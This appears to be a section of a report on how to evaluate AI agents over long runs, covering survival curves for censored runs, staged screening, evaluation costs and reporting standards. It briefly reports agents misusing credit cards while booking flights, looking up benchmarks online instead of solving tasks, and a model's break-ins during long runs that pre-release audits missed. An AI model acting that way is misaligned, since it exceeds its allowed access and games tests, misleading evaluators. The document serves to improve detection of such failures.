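A survival curve includes each censored run up to the turn where it stopped. For example, an evaluator might start 100 runs and limit some to 100 turns, others to 200 and the rest to 300.

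| Turns | Runs at the start | Runs that fail | Clean runs that reach their limit | Clean in this stretch | Clean since turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 90% | 90% |
| 101–200 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 72% |
| 201–300 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 70% | 50% |

The last column is the product of the clean shares for all the stretches so far. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which here estimates a 50% chance of failure by turn 300. Dividing 26 failures by 100 runs gives only 26%, because it assumes the 60 clean runs that ended early would have stayed clean. Leaving out those 60 runs gives a higher figure, 65% (26 of 40), because it drops the clean runs that ended early but still counts the early failures. Neither simple rate shows that the risk rises from 10% in the first 100 turns to 30% in the last 100.

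The 50% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 66%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the last stretch, where only 20 runs remain. To narrow the interval, the evaluator needs more runs with a 300-turn limit.

The method also assumes that a run's limit is unrelated to its risk of failure. If an evaluator stops runs that start to look dangerous, the survival curve will be too optimistic. A token limit can cause a subtler bias, because an agent stuck in a loop may use up its tokens sooner. Evaluators can avoid both problems by randomly assigning each run a maximum number of turns before it starts.

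Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. Eight models, most of them small or old, could take a reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The models took the reward immediately in about 6% of runs but waited to the end in more than 80%, so the chance that a run still waiting would end at any later step was well under 1%. If the initial rate had continued, only 28% of runs would have reached the end. Because every run had the same limit, simple counting would give the same failure rate at step 20, but survival analysis also shows when the failures happened.

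A survival curve cannot extend beyond the longest run. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) correctly treats dialogues that are still safe after ten turns as censored, but its data contain no evidence about later turns. Comparing two curves with a single number can also mislead. The most common method assumes that one system's hazard is the same multiple of the other's at every turn, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that key measures of drift violated this assumption in conversations with nine models.

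A test of ability can reasonably count a cut-off run as a failure. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) stopped agents after 120 seconds per question and marked unfinished answers wrong, which is fair if the test is meant to measure what an agent can do in two minutes.

### Short screens before long runs

Evaluators who don't have the budget for long runs on every system can test in stages. They give every system a short screening test, then give long runs to those that pass or score so close to the threshold that luck could have decided the result. Flash-HELM, a reduced version of the benchmark collection HELM, sorts models roughly with low-compute tests and reserves detailed testing for the leaders. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that HELM's rankings stayed nearly the same with 100 to 200 times less computing.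 The best comparable reduction for agent benchmarks was a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Suppose a screen costs $50 and a long test $2,000. Giving 100 systems the long test would cost $200,000. Screening them all and giving the long test to the best 20 would cost $45,000. How many of the ten strongest systems get through depends on how closely short and long results are related. If both sets of scores follow bell curves:

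| Correlation between short and long results | Of the ten strongest in long tests, number that pass the screen |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 |

For misconduct, the correlation between short-run and long-run results may be close to zero. Audits of Claude Mythos 5 before its release found nothing that predicted the break-ins during its much longer runs. When misconduct appears only late in a run, finding none in short runs does not justify skipping the long ones.

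To check the screen, the evaluator has to give the long test to some systems that failed the screen. This check detects only large errors. If ten of the 80 rejected systems take the long test and none does well, up to 19 of the 80 could still be strong, at 95% confidence.

Some systems also pass a screen by luck, so the final estimate should come from fresh runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare* (2026), a study of small coding agents, reran its baseline agent alongside the candidates in every screening and confirmation round. On 128 tasks, the baseline succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, so a candidate's lead of one percentage point could easily be chance. Most of the repeats added little, because the baseline failed 83 of the tasks in all eight runs. The published variances imply a ρ of about 0.66, so 512 runs give about as much information as 170 single runs on different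 tasks.

Another way to save money is to stop a run once its result seems clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts an agent's outcome partway through and ends the run if the prediction is confident enough. This method used far fewer steps and tokens while preserving success rates and rankings. It is less suitable for detecting late failures that give no early sign.

### What long evaluations cost

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks, or just under $2 per run. Longer tasks cost far more. PaperBench, which gives an agent up to 12 hours of computing to try to reproduce each of 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per pass, or $475 per paper. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000 for the leaderboard and more than $75,000 for PaperBench. These figures are for older models, and the cost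 for a newer one depends on its price per token and how many tokens it uses.

Long evaluations also take a lot of staff time. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should finish in about a day, but METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Software breaks, tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs.

Human baselines add to the cost. For its baselines, RE-Bench used 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or as many as 568 hours of work. A researcher at METR called both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive".

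Nobody can read all the transcripts of a large evaluation. Kapoor and Stroebl's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per run. At 250 words a minute, a person would need almost six hours to read one run and about 125,000 hours to read them all, though the true time would be lower because logs of model calls often repeat earlier text. They used a language model to search the logs, and found agents misusing credit cards when booking flights and looking up the benchmark online instead of solving the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check such automated readings against human judgments on a representative sample.

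These costs change the best length of a run. In the earlier example, paying someone 50 cents to read each turn would raise the cost of a turn to 70 cents and cut the best length from 30 turns to 16. If each run instead needed its own $500 scenario, the best length would rise to about 150 turns.

### What a report has to state

A clean result over 10,000 turns could come from ten runs or from a thousand, and the two are very different evidence. Readers need the following details to tell what a test's length adds:

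| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of tasks, runs per task and turns per run | Avoid counting repeats as independent evidence |
| Every limit on turns, tokens and time, and how many runs reached it | Judge whether the system had enough room to succeed or misbehave |
| How cut-off runs were scored | Tell a failure from an unfinished attempt |
| Results for each run, with the turn at which each event happened | Estimate ρ and draw a survival curve |
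| The stopping rule, and when the evaluator chose it | Rule out stopping at a convenient moment |
| The screening rule, and any long tests of rejected systems | Judge what the screen may have missed |
| The smallest difference the test could reliably detect | Interpret a finding of no difference |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example of missing detail. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led Claude 2 to give a harmful response. One of them worked in about half of the attempts, but Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate how often a response was harmful. If a test finds no harmful responses, readers cannot even estimate ρ from the data, which makes the number of separate runs and prompts essential.

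Current guidance covers only part of the table. The International Network recommends calculating the number of items needed, documenting the number of repeats, keeping full logs and reporting uncertainty. Its guidance does not cover tests of agents, though it notes that many of the same practices apply to them. It also does not ask evaluators to report how many runs reached a limit. AISI warns that a single score does not show how much computing the agent was allowed to use.

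The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing, running and reporting tests. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of repeats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how much results vary on each task. These changes would give readers what they need to calculate ρ, but not to judge the effect of a turn limit.

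Some researchers already report more. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the design effect and the smallest detectable difference for its experiments. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) states that it has 24 tasks, each worth about 4.2 percentage points, that its main conditions use one run per task, and that its results include runs that reached the output limit. These details show readers that a four-point lead on that benchmark may come from one run of one task.
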